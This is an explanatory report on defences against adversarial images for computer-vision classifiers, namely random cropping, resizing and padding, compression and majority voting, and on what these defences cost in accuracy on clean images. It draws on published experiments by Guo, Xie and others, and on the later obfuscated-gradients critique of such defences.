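# Cropping, resizing and majority voting as defences against adversarial images, and what they cost on clean images

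## Adversarial images, transformed copies and votes

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a computer-vision model produce a wrong output. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues made imperceptible changes to photographs that caused neural networks to mislabel them, in one case labelling a dog as an ostrich.

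Some of the defences that researchers have tried since then change the image and leave the model alone. They apply an input transformation, such as cropping, resizing, compressing or adding noise, before the image reaches the model. Often they make several altered copies, run each through the model and combine the answers by a vote or an average. These defences are easy to try because the model doesn't need retraining, but they can reduce accuracy on clean images, those that nobody has attacked. Clean images go through the same transformations, and a model may misclassify a crop of a photograph that it would have classified correctly whole. Clean accuracy, the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly with the defence switched on, measures this effect.

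The early work, from 2017, concerns classifiers, which assign an image to one class from a fixed list. Later work applies the idea to vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text.

### Images and the size of a change

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide, a common input size for classifiers, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in total. In this report, the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most image files allow 256 levels per value, so the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004. The classifier turns the array into a probability for each class and outputs the class with the highest probability.

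The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial image x′ and the original x, written δ = x′ − x. It needs a size limit, since an attacker without one could simply swap the photograph for another. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the two measures that matter most here:

- The maximum change, or L∞ size, is the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
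- The Euclidean, or L2, size is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes: √(Σ δᵢ²).

Maximum change and Euclidean size can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Moving all 150,528 values in an image by 1/255 gives a maximum change of 0.004 and a Euclidean size of about 1.5. Moving a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. A limit of 8/255 on the maximum change, a common choice, therefore allows the first perturbation and forbids the second, while a Euclidean limit of 1.2 does the reverse. Some experimenters report a relative size, dividing the Euclidean size of the perturbation by that of the image. With an adversarial patch, the attacker may instead change pixels arbitrarily, but only inside one small region.

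*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why changing pixel values by one brightness step can matter. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values, a step of 1/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum grows by about 5.9. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

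### Four common attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with each pixel value. An attack is called untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one.

**Fast gradient sign** changes every pixel value in a single step, adding or subtracting the same amount ε, whichever raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) introduces it with the standard example, in which a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changes a model's answer from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

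**Projected gradient descent** repeats that step many times at a smaller size, pulling the image back within the allowed limit after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and repeatedly reached similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better. Iterated fast gradient sign, which many older experiments use, is nearly the same procedure without the random start.

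**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean distance, that changes a classifier's answer. It approximates the classifier near the image with a linear one, moves the image to the linear classifier's nearest decision boundary (the border between two classes), and repeats until the answer changes. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than those of fast gradient sign, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

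**Carlini-Wagner** attacks minimise the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that stays positive until the model misclassifies the image. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test it, and the attacks succeeded on every image.

These differences affect how much a successful defence proves. DeepFool stops about 2% beyond the boundary, so almost any slight disturbance may move the image back across it, and a high recovery rate against this attack is weak evidence. A Carlini-Wagner attack with its margin set to zero is a similarly weak test, while a higher margin pushes the image deeper into the wrong class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the inventors of the fast gradient sign attack never meant it as a strong test,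 and they advise against using it alone.

### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images on which the model is correct under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Both figures depend heavily on what the attacker knew.

A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internals, but can compute a perturbation on a substitute model that often works on the target too. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the model's full parameters but doesn't know that a defence has been added. A white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence.

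Terms for what an attacker knows vary between papers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a "zero-knowledge" adversary has the model but is unaware of the defence, which is Guo's gray-box case. Akhtar and colleagues report the same term being used for attackers who know nothing about the model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, call an attack by someone unaware of the defence a "vanilla attack". It is safer to check what the attacker had in each paper than to rely on the term.

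Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows the defence method, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to image models. The defender may keep secrets such as new random numbers drawn for each image, but not the method that uses them. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of it. Against random transformations, the usual attack is expectation over transformation (EOT), which seeks one perturbation that fools the model on average over the random changes.

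Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". They reason that attackers tuned existing methods against existing defences, so an old attack may fail on a new defence only because it was tuned against others, and a slightly modified version might still succeed.

### Votes and averages

If h is the model and g is the transformation, the undefended system computes h(x) and the defended system computes h(g(x)). The defence needs to make h(g(x′)) correct for an adversarial image x′ while keeping h(g(x)) correct for a clean image x.

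There is some reason to expect the first. An attacker who does not know about g fits the perturbation to h, value by value, for one position and scale of the picture. Cropping and rescaling change that position and scale. Guo and colleagues crop images for this reason, and Xie and colleagues suspect that perturbations from iterative attacks fit one network so closely that resizing or compression may destroy their structure. An attacker who knows g can optimise against h(g(x)) directly, which makes this argument much weaker.

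When g is random, the defender can draw it m times to get m views of the same image. A majority vote takes the top class from each view and returns the most common one. Averaging sums the class probabilities over the views and returns the class with the highest total.

Majority voting and averaging can give different results. Suppose a classifier assigns "panda" 0.55 and "gibbon" 0.45 on two transformed copies, and "panda" 0.05 and "gibbon" 0.95 on a third. Panda wins the vote two to one, but the average scores are 0.38 for panda and 0.62 for gibbon, so averaging selects gibbon. Voting ignores confidence, which helps when the wrong predictions are the confident ones, as is common on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an average confidence of 97.6% on the adversarial digits that one of their networks misclassified, but they did not transform the images first, and doing so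 may well lower the confidence. On clean images, confidence is often worth keeping, because a copy that cuts off half the object tends to produce a low-confidence prediction.

Papers sometimes blur the distinction between majority voting and averaging. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites Guo's defence as an example of majority voting, but Guo and colleagues describe an average.

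### The arithmetic of voting

Take 11 views, each correct with probability p and independent of the others. With two classes the vote is right when at least six views are right, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11.

For p = 0.6, the vote is correct about 75% of the time, and for p = 0.4, about 25%. With 101 views, these figures become roughly 98% and 2%. Voting amplifies whatever answer most views produce, correct or not, on clean and attacked images alike. If a transformation leaves a single view correct only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy further.

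The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic when there are many classes. If four of the 11 views are right and the other seven are spread over several wrong classes, with at most three votes each, the right answer still wins. The 25% is therefore a lower bound when errors scatter, but it is close to the actual figure when they collect on one class, which is the aim of a targeted attack.

Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic calculation in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, though only as an idealised thought experiment. If each view errs independently with probability ε, then all m views err with probability εᵐ. For ε = 0.4 and 11 views, that is about 1 in 24,000. But a majority vote between two classes fails if at least six of the 11 views err, which is more likely than all 11 erring.

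### Why copies of one image err together

In practice, the views are not independent, because they all come from one photograph and pass through one model. If the object is small or half in shadow, it will be hard to recognise in most crops. Every crop also contains part of any perturbation that covers the whole picture.

*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (Kimura, 2024) analyses how averaging predictions across views affects squared error. If the views' errors average zero and are uncorrelated, averaging m views divides the error by m. If instead every pair of errors has correlation ρ and all views are equally accurate, Kimura's general formula simplifies to show that a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of the error remains. With eleven views, 9% of the original error remains if the errors are uncorrelated, compared with 91% at a correlation of 0.9. Adding more views at that correlation cannot reduce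 the share below 90%. Kimura expects very high correlations in practice because all views share the model, and concludes that many views are redundant. In a small simulation, dropping one view did no harm in 38% of trials at a correlation of 0.33 and in 49% at 0.99.

Voting can lower accuracy when errors are dependent across views. Suppose half of all images are easy, with each view right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with each view right 30% of the time. The average view is right 60% of the time, as in the example above. With two classes, an 11-view vote gets nearly all the easy images right but only about 8% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is about 54%, compared with 60% for a single view and the 75% calculated by assuming independence.

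Kimura also writes the squared error of an average as the views' mean error minus a term for their disagreement, so good views are individually accurate and make different mistakes. These aims conflict, because a harsher crop produces both more variety and more errors. Bai and colleagues derive a similar split for two views. When the views are equally accurate, combining them lowers the error by a quarter of the rate at which they disagree. This gain depends on counting a tie as a quarter of an error, and it disappears if ties are settled by a coin toss.

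Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* that averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image can raise overall accuracy while still turning many correct answers into wrong ones.

### Two ways of counting clean accuracy

Guo and colleagues measure clean accuracy on all test images. Their undefended classifier gets 76% of the ImageNet images right, and they treat that as the ceiling for any defence. Xie and colleagues instead use 5,000 images that all four of their networks classify correctly, so undefended accuracy starts at 100%. They reason that attacking an image the model already gets wrong is less meaningful. Kou and colleagues follow the same convention.

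A made-up example shows how much the figures can differ. An undefended model classifies 760 of 1,000 clean images correctly. With the defence on, it still classifies 722 of those correctly, plus 20 of the other 240.

| Images counted | Undefended | Defended | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76.0% | 74.2% | 1.8 points |
| Only the 760 already right | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 points |

Both rows describe the same defence, but the second has the higher accuracy and the larger loss because it leaves out the 20 images that the defence repaired. Overall accuracy is a·r + (1 − a)·s, where a is the model's undefended accuracy, r is the share of right answers that survive, and s is the share of wrong answers that the defence corrects. A reader needs all three values to convert one figure into the other, and s can't be measured by testing only images the model already gets right. Xie's selection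 probably makes the defence look slightly better still, since images that four networks all classify correctly are likely to be easier than average.

Attacked images raise the same difficulty. Kou and colleagues count only images on which the attack succeeded, so accuracy without the defence is 0% and accuracy with it is a recovery rate. Suppose an attack on the same 1,000 images makes the model misclassify 700 of the 760 it had classified correctly. With the defence, the model classifies 350 of those 700 correctly, along with 57 of the 60 on which the attack failed. The recovery rate is 50%, but robust accuracy over all 1,000 images is 40.7%, assuming the 240 misclassified before the attack stay wrong.

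## Averaging thirty random crops on ImageNet

In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested cropping and four other input transformations on ImageNet. Three earlier studies had reported that ordinary image processing could undo an attack.

### Earlier observations

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, cropped each attacked photograph and enlarged the crop to the network's input size. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring guesses. One of their attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct class out of the top five. It cut the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping each attacked image to a box that human annotators had drawn around the object restored accuracy to 78.0%. A real defender has no such box, so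 they also tried three crops around the spots that a separate program rated most eye-catching, which gave 70.8%.

Attacks such as DeepFool, which stop at the smallest successful perturbation, are easy to undo. When Luo and colleagues fixed the average change at 5.3 brightness levels out of 255, AlexNet's accuracy fell to 11.7%, and averaging over ten large crops raised it only to 47.8%. When they attacked the object crop directly, accuracy on that crop fell to 1.8%, but shifting the crop slightly raised it to 76.8%. They concluded that a defender can always switch to a different crop. But their attack targeted only one crop, and an attacker who expects the switch could target many at once.

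Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, used a much milder crop on handwritten digits, trimming each 28×28-pixel image to 27×27 and enlarging it again. One such crop corrected 78% of the digits that fast gradient sign had altered, and summing the predictions from five crops corrected 91%. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.96% to 98.35% with one crop and to 98.67% with five.

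This was also an easy test, because the attack raised ε only until the network misclassified the digit. Images of digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding every pixel to black or white corrected 99% of the attacked images. Graese and colleagues concluded that for reading text, adversarial images were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They made an exception for attackers who can give the network a file directly, without a camera or scanner, as in all the ImageNet experiments in this section.

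In the third study, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) compressed attacked ImageNet photographs without shifting them, saving them as JPEG files at quality 75 out of 100. Their network classified 58% of clean images correctly.

| Size of perturbation | Attacked | Attacked, then compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
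| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. They took the changes that JPEG had made to the images with the smallest perturbation, shuffled them among the pixels and added the result to the attacked images. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depends on which changes JPEG makes and where. They suggested that the network had learned almost entirely from JPEG files and that small perturbations lie mostly outside what such files contain, but they did not consider this settled. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the gain mainly to the loss of high-frequency content (brightness changes over very short distances).

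### The procedure

The cropping defence that Guo and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. Choose 30 random positions for a square of 90×90 pixels within the 224×224 input image.
2. Enlarge each square to 224×224 pixels.
3. Run all 30 through the classifier, a ResNet-50 (a widely used network with 50 layers).
4. Average the 30 sets of predictions and return the class with the highest average.

Each crop contains 8,100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 16%. Enlarging the crop makes everything in it about 2.5 times as wide and tall. The crop can come from 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions, so an attacker cannot know in advance which 30 the defender will draw.

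The crops don't cover the picture evenly. If every position is equally likely, a pixel at the centre falls inside 44% of crops, or about 13 of the 30, while a corner pixel falls inside only one of the 18,225 possible crops. The average therefore depends mostly on the middle of the picture, which suits photographs with a centred subject. The defence runs the classifier 30 times for every image.

### Why moving and enlarging a perturbation weakens it

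Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a linear approximation. Close to a given photograph x, the network's score for the correct class behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights w. Cropping and enlarging, written T, are linear operations as well, so the score of a cropped adversarial image splits into two parts:

w·T(x + δ) = w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The score of a cropped adversarial image is the score of the clean crop plus the effect of the perturbation. The clean crop's score should stay high, because the network was trained on objects at many positions and sizes. The perturbation looks nothing like an object, so there is no reason to expect the network's tolerance for moved and resized objects to extend to it. When the two parts were measured separately, cropping changed the perturbation's contribution much more than the clean image's.

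The linear model from the first section gives an idea of how large the loss could be. In that model, 150,528 steps of 1/255, each with the same sign as its weight, raised the sum by 5.9. If a shift pairs each step with an unrelated weight of the same average size, about half of the steps lower the sum and largely cancel the rest. The total is then typically smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528, which reduces it from 5.9 to about 0.015.

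In real networks, the perturbation keeps far more of its effect than that. Neighbouring weights resemble each other, and a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 applies the same small filters at every position, so a pattern that misleads it in one place may still mislead it a few pixels away. In the digit experiments of Graese and colleagues, shifting the image by one pixel corrected 65% of the attacked digits, compared with 78% for the crop that also changed the digits' size.

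Cropping out the background gives little protection by itself. When Luo and colleagues applied only the part of the perturbation on the object, accuracy fell about as far as with the whole perturbation. Applying only the background part left accuracy about 40 points higher. A crop that contains the object therefore also contains the most harmful part of the perturbation, so the protection must come from changing the object's position and scale.

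Averaging adds something on top. At the fixed perturbation size above, AlexNet's accuracy was 40.2% with three crops and 47.8% with ten.

### The other four transformations

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of eight levels (3 bits) instead of 256. About 32 neighbouring levels merge into one, so rounding removes a one-level change in roughly 31 values out of 32 and enlarges it to a full step on the coarser scale in the other. A perturbation of 8/255 pushes about a quarter of the values across a boundary, which may be why the method is weak against anything but very small perturbations. Other researchers use the same rounding to detect attacks.

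**JPEG compression** is the method that Dziugaite and her co-authors had tried, again at quality 75.

**Total variance minimisation** discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It looks for the image z that minimises

(distance between z and the input on the retained pixels) + 0.03 · TV(z)

where TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns of pixels. A smooth image has a low total variation. The perturbation is a fine-grained pattern and raises TV a good deal, so the minimisation tends to remove it, along with some real texture.

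Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5×5 pixels from ImageNet's training images. For each small area of the input, the program uses either the most similar patch or a random one of the ten most similar. It joins overlapping patches along the least visible seam. The result contains no pixels from the attacker's image, so the attacker can influence only which patches the program chooses.

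### Accuracy under attack

In the first experiment, the classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the defender transformed images only at test time. The attacker knew all the network's parameters but did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues used four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterated version, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They enlarged the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbations beyond the smallest size that fools the classifier, so their test is harder for the defence than one using the minimum-size attacks of 2015 and 2016.

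Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image, except for fast gradient sign, which failed on 10-20%. With the 30 crops, the network classified 40-60% of attacked images correctly, depending on the attack and the size of the perturbation. Total variance minimisation and quilting reached 30-40%. Quilting lost hardly any accuracy as the perturbations grew, as expected, since it discards the attacker's pixels, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

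Cropping lowers accuracy on clean images from the undefended model's 76% to 65.41%, so 76% is too high a ceiling for judging the defence. Where the defence still classified 60% of attacked images correctly, the crops probably caused more of the shortfall from 76% than the attack did.

### Why cropping misclassifies clean images

Cropping lowers clean accuracy by 10.6 points, partly because the crops cut off part of the object or miss it. An object wider or taller than 90 pixels (40% of the image's width) cannot fit in one crop. Smaller objects can fit but are seldom wholly inside. A 60×60-pixel object in the exact centre is complete in about 5% of crop positions, or one or two crops out of 30. If the same object is in a corner, 80% of positions miss it completely.

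Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, measured how often random crops miss the labelled object. They tested the crops commonly used in training, which cover 8% to 100% of the image, by drawing 100 from each of 50,000 photographs and comparing them with boxes around the object. The crop missed the box entirely in 8% of cases. Only 23.5% of crops had an overlap above one half, where overlap is the area the crop and box share divided by the total area they cover. A low overlap isn't always harmful, since a crop may contain the whole object and a lot of background. But the defence's crops are near the small end of the training range, so they probably miss the object more than 8% of the time.

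A crop that misses the labelled object may contain another one. Yun and colleagues show a photograph labelled "ox" that also includes a barn and a fence. A crop of the barn can lead the network to predict "barn" confidently, which counts as an error and carries full weight in the average. A crop of plain grass probably does less harm, because the network is likely to spread its probability over many classes.

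Even a crop that fits the object exactly removes its surroundings, which networks use as evidence. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) drew new boxes around the objects in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested recent models on the crops. With only the largest box in each image, accuracy fell by 8.7 to 11 points for four classifiers trained on ImageNet-style labels, and by 5.6 points for Gemma 4, a model that handles both images and text. When every box was tested separately, including those around minor objects, accuracy fell by 33.5 points for EVA-02, the most accurate of the classifiers, and by 15.7 points for Gemma 4. Accuracy was 6 to 20 points higher on wider crops, which included as much of the surroundings as possible without touching another object, than on the tight ones. The wider crops excluded objects whose boxes overlapped, so some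 of that gain may come from easier images.

In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, by contrast, cropping clean images to the object raised the older networks' top-5 accuracy by two to six points, and averaging ten large crops raised it by two to four. Their large crops discarded only about 21% of the picture, compared with 84% here, which explains the gain from averaging. The gain from cropping to the object is harder to reconcile with the 2026 measurements. Top-5 accuracy is a looser measure, and removing clutter may have helped the weaker networks of 2015 more than losing context hurt them.

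Cropping also changes how large the object appears. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, point out that standard training already creates a mismatch in apparent size. The network trains on random parts of the photograph, enlarged to the input size, but at test time it usually gets one large crop from the centre. They calculate that objects therefore appear, on average, only 0.80 times as large at test time as in training. Convolutional networks have no built-in tolerance for changes of scale and have to learn it from examples.

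The 90×90 crops instead make objects about twice their average training size, because 0.80 multiplied by the enlargement of 2.49 is about 2. Training crops vary so much that the same object can appear between 0.8 and 2.9 times as large as it does in training, depending on the training crop.

However, size alone seems to explain only a small part of the loss. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 224×224-pixel images and tested it at other resolutions, keeping the same part of the photograph in view. Accuracy was 77.0% at 224 pixels, peaked at 78.4% at 288 and was still 76.6% at 448, where objects appear twice as large. Doubling an object's size while keeping all of it visible therefore lowered accuracy by less than half a point. They warn that enlarging an object without also enlarging the input is worse, because the crop may then show only a detail of the object or miss it. Their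 larger images also contained real extra detail, whereas the defence stretches 8,100 pixels to fill 50,176, which blurs the picture.

### What retraining restores

The remaining cause is that the network was trained on few or no such images. This accounted for nearly all of the lost accuracy on handwritten digits. In the tests by Graese and colleagues, shifting clean digits by one pixel lowered accuracy from 98.96% to 94.95%, and further training on a mixture of clean and transformed digits raised it to 99.17%. The same training did not always help on attacked digits. With five crops, the network classified 91% of the fast gradient sign images correctly before retraining and 82% after.

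The ResNet-50 used on ImageNet had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images, as is standard, but not on images produced by the other four transformations. Guo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why cropping did best in the first experiment. But the training crops did not match the defence's very closely. If training crops cover 8% to 100% of the picture, with every share equally likely, only about 9% of them are as small as the ones in the defence.

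They then trained new networks on images processed with each transformation. Clean accuracy was 69.66% with quilting and 66.29% with total variance minimisation. These are 6.3 and 9.7 points below the undefended 76%, and cropping was 10.6 points below. Quilting had the smallest gap even though it had severely reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy. Retraining cannot recover what a transformation removes from an image, and of the three, cropping removes the most from each view.

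Combining methods narrowed the gap further. Averaging quilting and ten total-variance reconstructions gave 72.38% accuracy on clean images. Also averaging over ten random crops lowered this to 72.14%, but raised accuracy on attacked images by about one point. More accurate networks did better, and Inception-v4 reached 75.10% with all three methods. That figure is not comparable with the 76%, which is for ResNet-50.

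The retrained networks' accuracy under attack depends on which network the attacker had. When the attacker computed the perturbations on the ordinary ResNet-50, the network retrained for quilting classified 64-66% of attacked images correctly. When the attacker had the retrained network itself, accuracy fell to 31-40%, so about half of the accuracy in the first test came from the attacker having the wrong network.

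The full results below are for an attacker with the right network, at a relative perturbation size of 0.06. In a picture of medium brightness, that is a typical change of about 8/255 per value.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
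| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

Cropping has the lowest clean accuracy of the three and the highest accuracy against every attack except Carlini-Wagner. Its accuracy under attack is still 16 to 24 points lower than its clean accuracy. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which involve no randomness, did poorly in this test.

Guo and colleagues also tested a network that other researchers had trained on adversarial images. It classified 80.3% of clean images correctly and 69.15% of those altered by fast gradient sign, the attack it had trained on, but only 1.84% of the DeepFool images. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations in one respect, because the attacker did not know they were part of the defence.

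For every figure in the table, the attacker had the retrained network but computed each perturbation as if the image would reach it unchanged. Guo and colleagues expected total variance minimisation and quilting to hold up against a better-informed attacker, because both are random and an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through them. Cropping is also random, but computing gradients through it is easy because it only selects pixels and interpolates between them. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed against their defences to future work, and in 2018 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* described attacks that circumvented defences of this kind.

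## Random resizing and padding, and the attacks that averaged over it

Also in 2017, Xie and colleagues tested a milder ImageNet defence against several attackers who had partial knowledge of it. The defence keeps the whole photograph and changes only its size and position.

### Resizing, padding and 12,528 patterns

Their networks take images of 299×299 pixels. The defence has three steps:

1. Draw a random whole number r from 299 to 330 and resize the image to r×r pixels.
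2. Place it at a random position in a 331×331 frame and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
3. Run the framed image through the network once and return the top class.

The defence needs no retraining and, in this basic form, no vote, so it takes hardly any longer than the network alone.

An image r pixels wide can start at 332 − r different columns and as many rows, which gives (332 − r)² positions. At r = 299 there are 33² = 1,089 of them, and at r = 330 only 2² = 4. Adding up all 32 sizes gives the number of patterns:

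33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

Some patterns come up far more often than others. If every size is equally likely, half of all draws use one of the 16 sizes with r of at least 315, which together allow only 1,784 patterns.

### The cost on clean images

Xie measured clean accuracy on images that all four networks classified correctly without the defence. With the defence on, accuracy was 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for ResNet-v2-101, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2, and 99.2% for a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 trained partly on adversarial images. The defence therefore lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Guo's crops lowered it by 10.6 points, but Guo measured accuracy on all images, including those the network already misclassified.

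Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, measured the loss of accuracy on clean images without selecting images in this way. Inception-v3 classified 78.0% of clean images correctly without the defence and 77.0% with it. This smaller loss is compatible with Xie's 2.7 points. If 97.3% of the correctly classified images remain correct under the defence, they account for 75.9 points, and the other 1.1 must come from images that the network classifies correctly only after resizing and padding. Those would be about 5% of the images it normally gets wrong.

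Random resizing and padding lowers clean accuracy only slightly because it removes almost nothing from the image. The whole object stays in view, unlike in many of Guo's crops, and is at most 10% larger than before. Standard ImageNet training already varies the size and position of objects by much more than this. The border of zeros is less like the training images, and it takes up between 0.6% and 18% of the frame. Xie and colleagues kept the range of sizes narrow because they expected a wide one to lower clean accuracy significantly.

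"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" also tested shrinking the image to between 267 and 298 pixels and padding it back to 299. Compared with enlarging the image, this reduced clean accuracy slightly further for three of the four networks, and accuracy under attack was a little lower for all four. The paper attributes this to the detail lost in shrinking.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

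Xie and colleagues considered three attackers, all of whom had the network's parameters. One was unaware of the defence. Another knew the procedure and computed the perturbation for a single pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The best informed looked for a perturbation that worked on 21 fixed patterns, made up of five sizes with the image in the centre or a corner. Because of the computation involved, they ran the 21-pattern attack on only 500 images. The results for Inception-v3 were:

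| Attack | Undefended | Defended, attacker unaware | Defended, one pattern | Defended, 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Against an attacker unaware of the defence and using DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, all four networks came within 1.6 points of their clean accuracy. The DeepFool result is weak evidence of protection because that attack makes minimal perturbations. Fast gradient sign, a simpler attack, did more damage. Xie and colleagues attribute this to its looser fit to one network. The adversarially trained network still had 94% to 96% accuracy against fast gradient sign when the attacker was unaware of the defence.

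Random colour changes gave much less protection than changes of position and size. Inception-v3 correctly classified only 34.5% of the Carlini-Wagner images with random brightness and 72.1% with random hue. This fits the idea that the perturbation depends on lining up with particular pixels.

Using 21 known patterns instead of one in the Carlini-Wagner attack cut accuracy by more than a third. The adversarially trained network still classified 86% to 94% of images correctly across all the attacks. Xie and colleagues did not try the strongest attack they could think of, which would consider all 12,528 patterns. They called it "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge.

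### Second place in the 2017 contest

Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences at the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017. Xie and colleagues entered the adversarially trained network with a stronger version of their defence. It averaged predictions over 30 random patterns, flipped the image left to right in about half of them, and used sizes from 310 to 330 pixels. The narrower range leaves 3,794 patterns, or 7,588 counting flips.

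Xie's entry came second among 107 defences, with an average accuracy of 92.4%. The same network without the transformations scored 77.3% and came 56th. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) also reports each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. This worst-case accuracy was 25.2% for Xie's entry and 1.9% for the network alone. The highest worst-case accuracy of any team was 53.6%, from the defence ranked 24th.

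The average overstates the defence's strength for two reasons. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 were targeted, a type the organisers describe as much weaker than untargeted attacks. More importantly, the attackers could neither see the defences nor send them test images, so they had to write programs that would fool unknown classifiers, with perturbations of 4/255 to 16/255. The 30 passes also slowed the entry, which took a median of 126 seconds per 100 images, compared with 17 for the network alone.

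### Obfuscated gradients

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested Guo's and Xie's defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They argue that many defences seem to work only because they spoil the gradient, so an iterative attack fails even though a small perturbation that fools the model still exists. The general problem is known as gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as a defence breaking the attacker's search without moving the boundaries between classes much.

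Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes this unavoidable. They distinguish three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients change with every random draw, so a gradient computed for one draw may mislead the attacker about the next.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become too large or too small to use, typically because the defence runs many computations in sequence.

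Xie's resizing and padding produces stochastic gradients, and so does Guo's cropping. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression shatter the gradient. Total variance minimisation and quilting have both effects.

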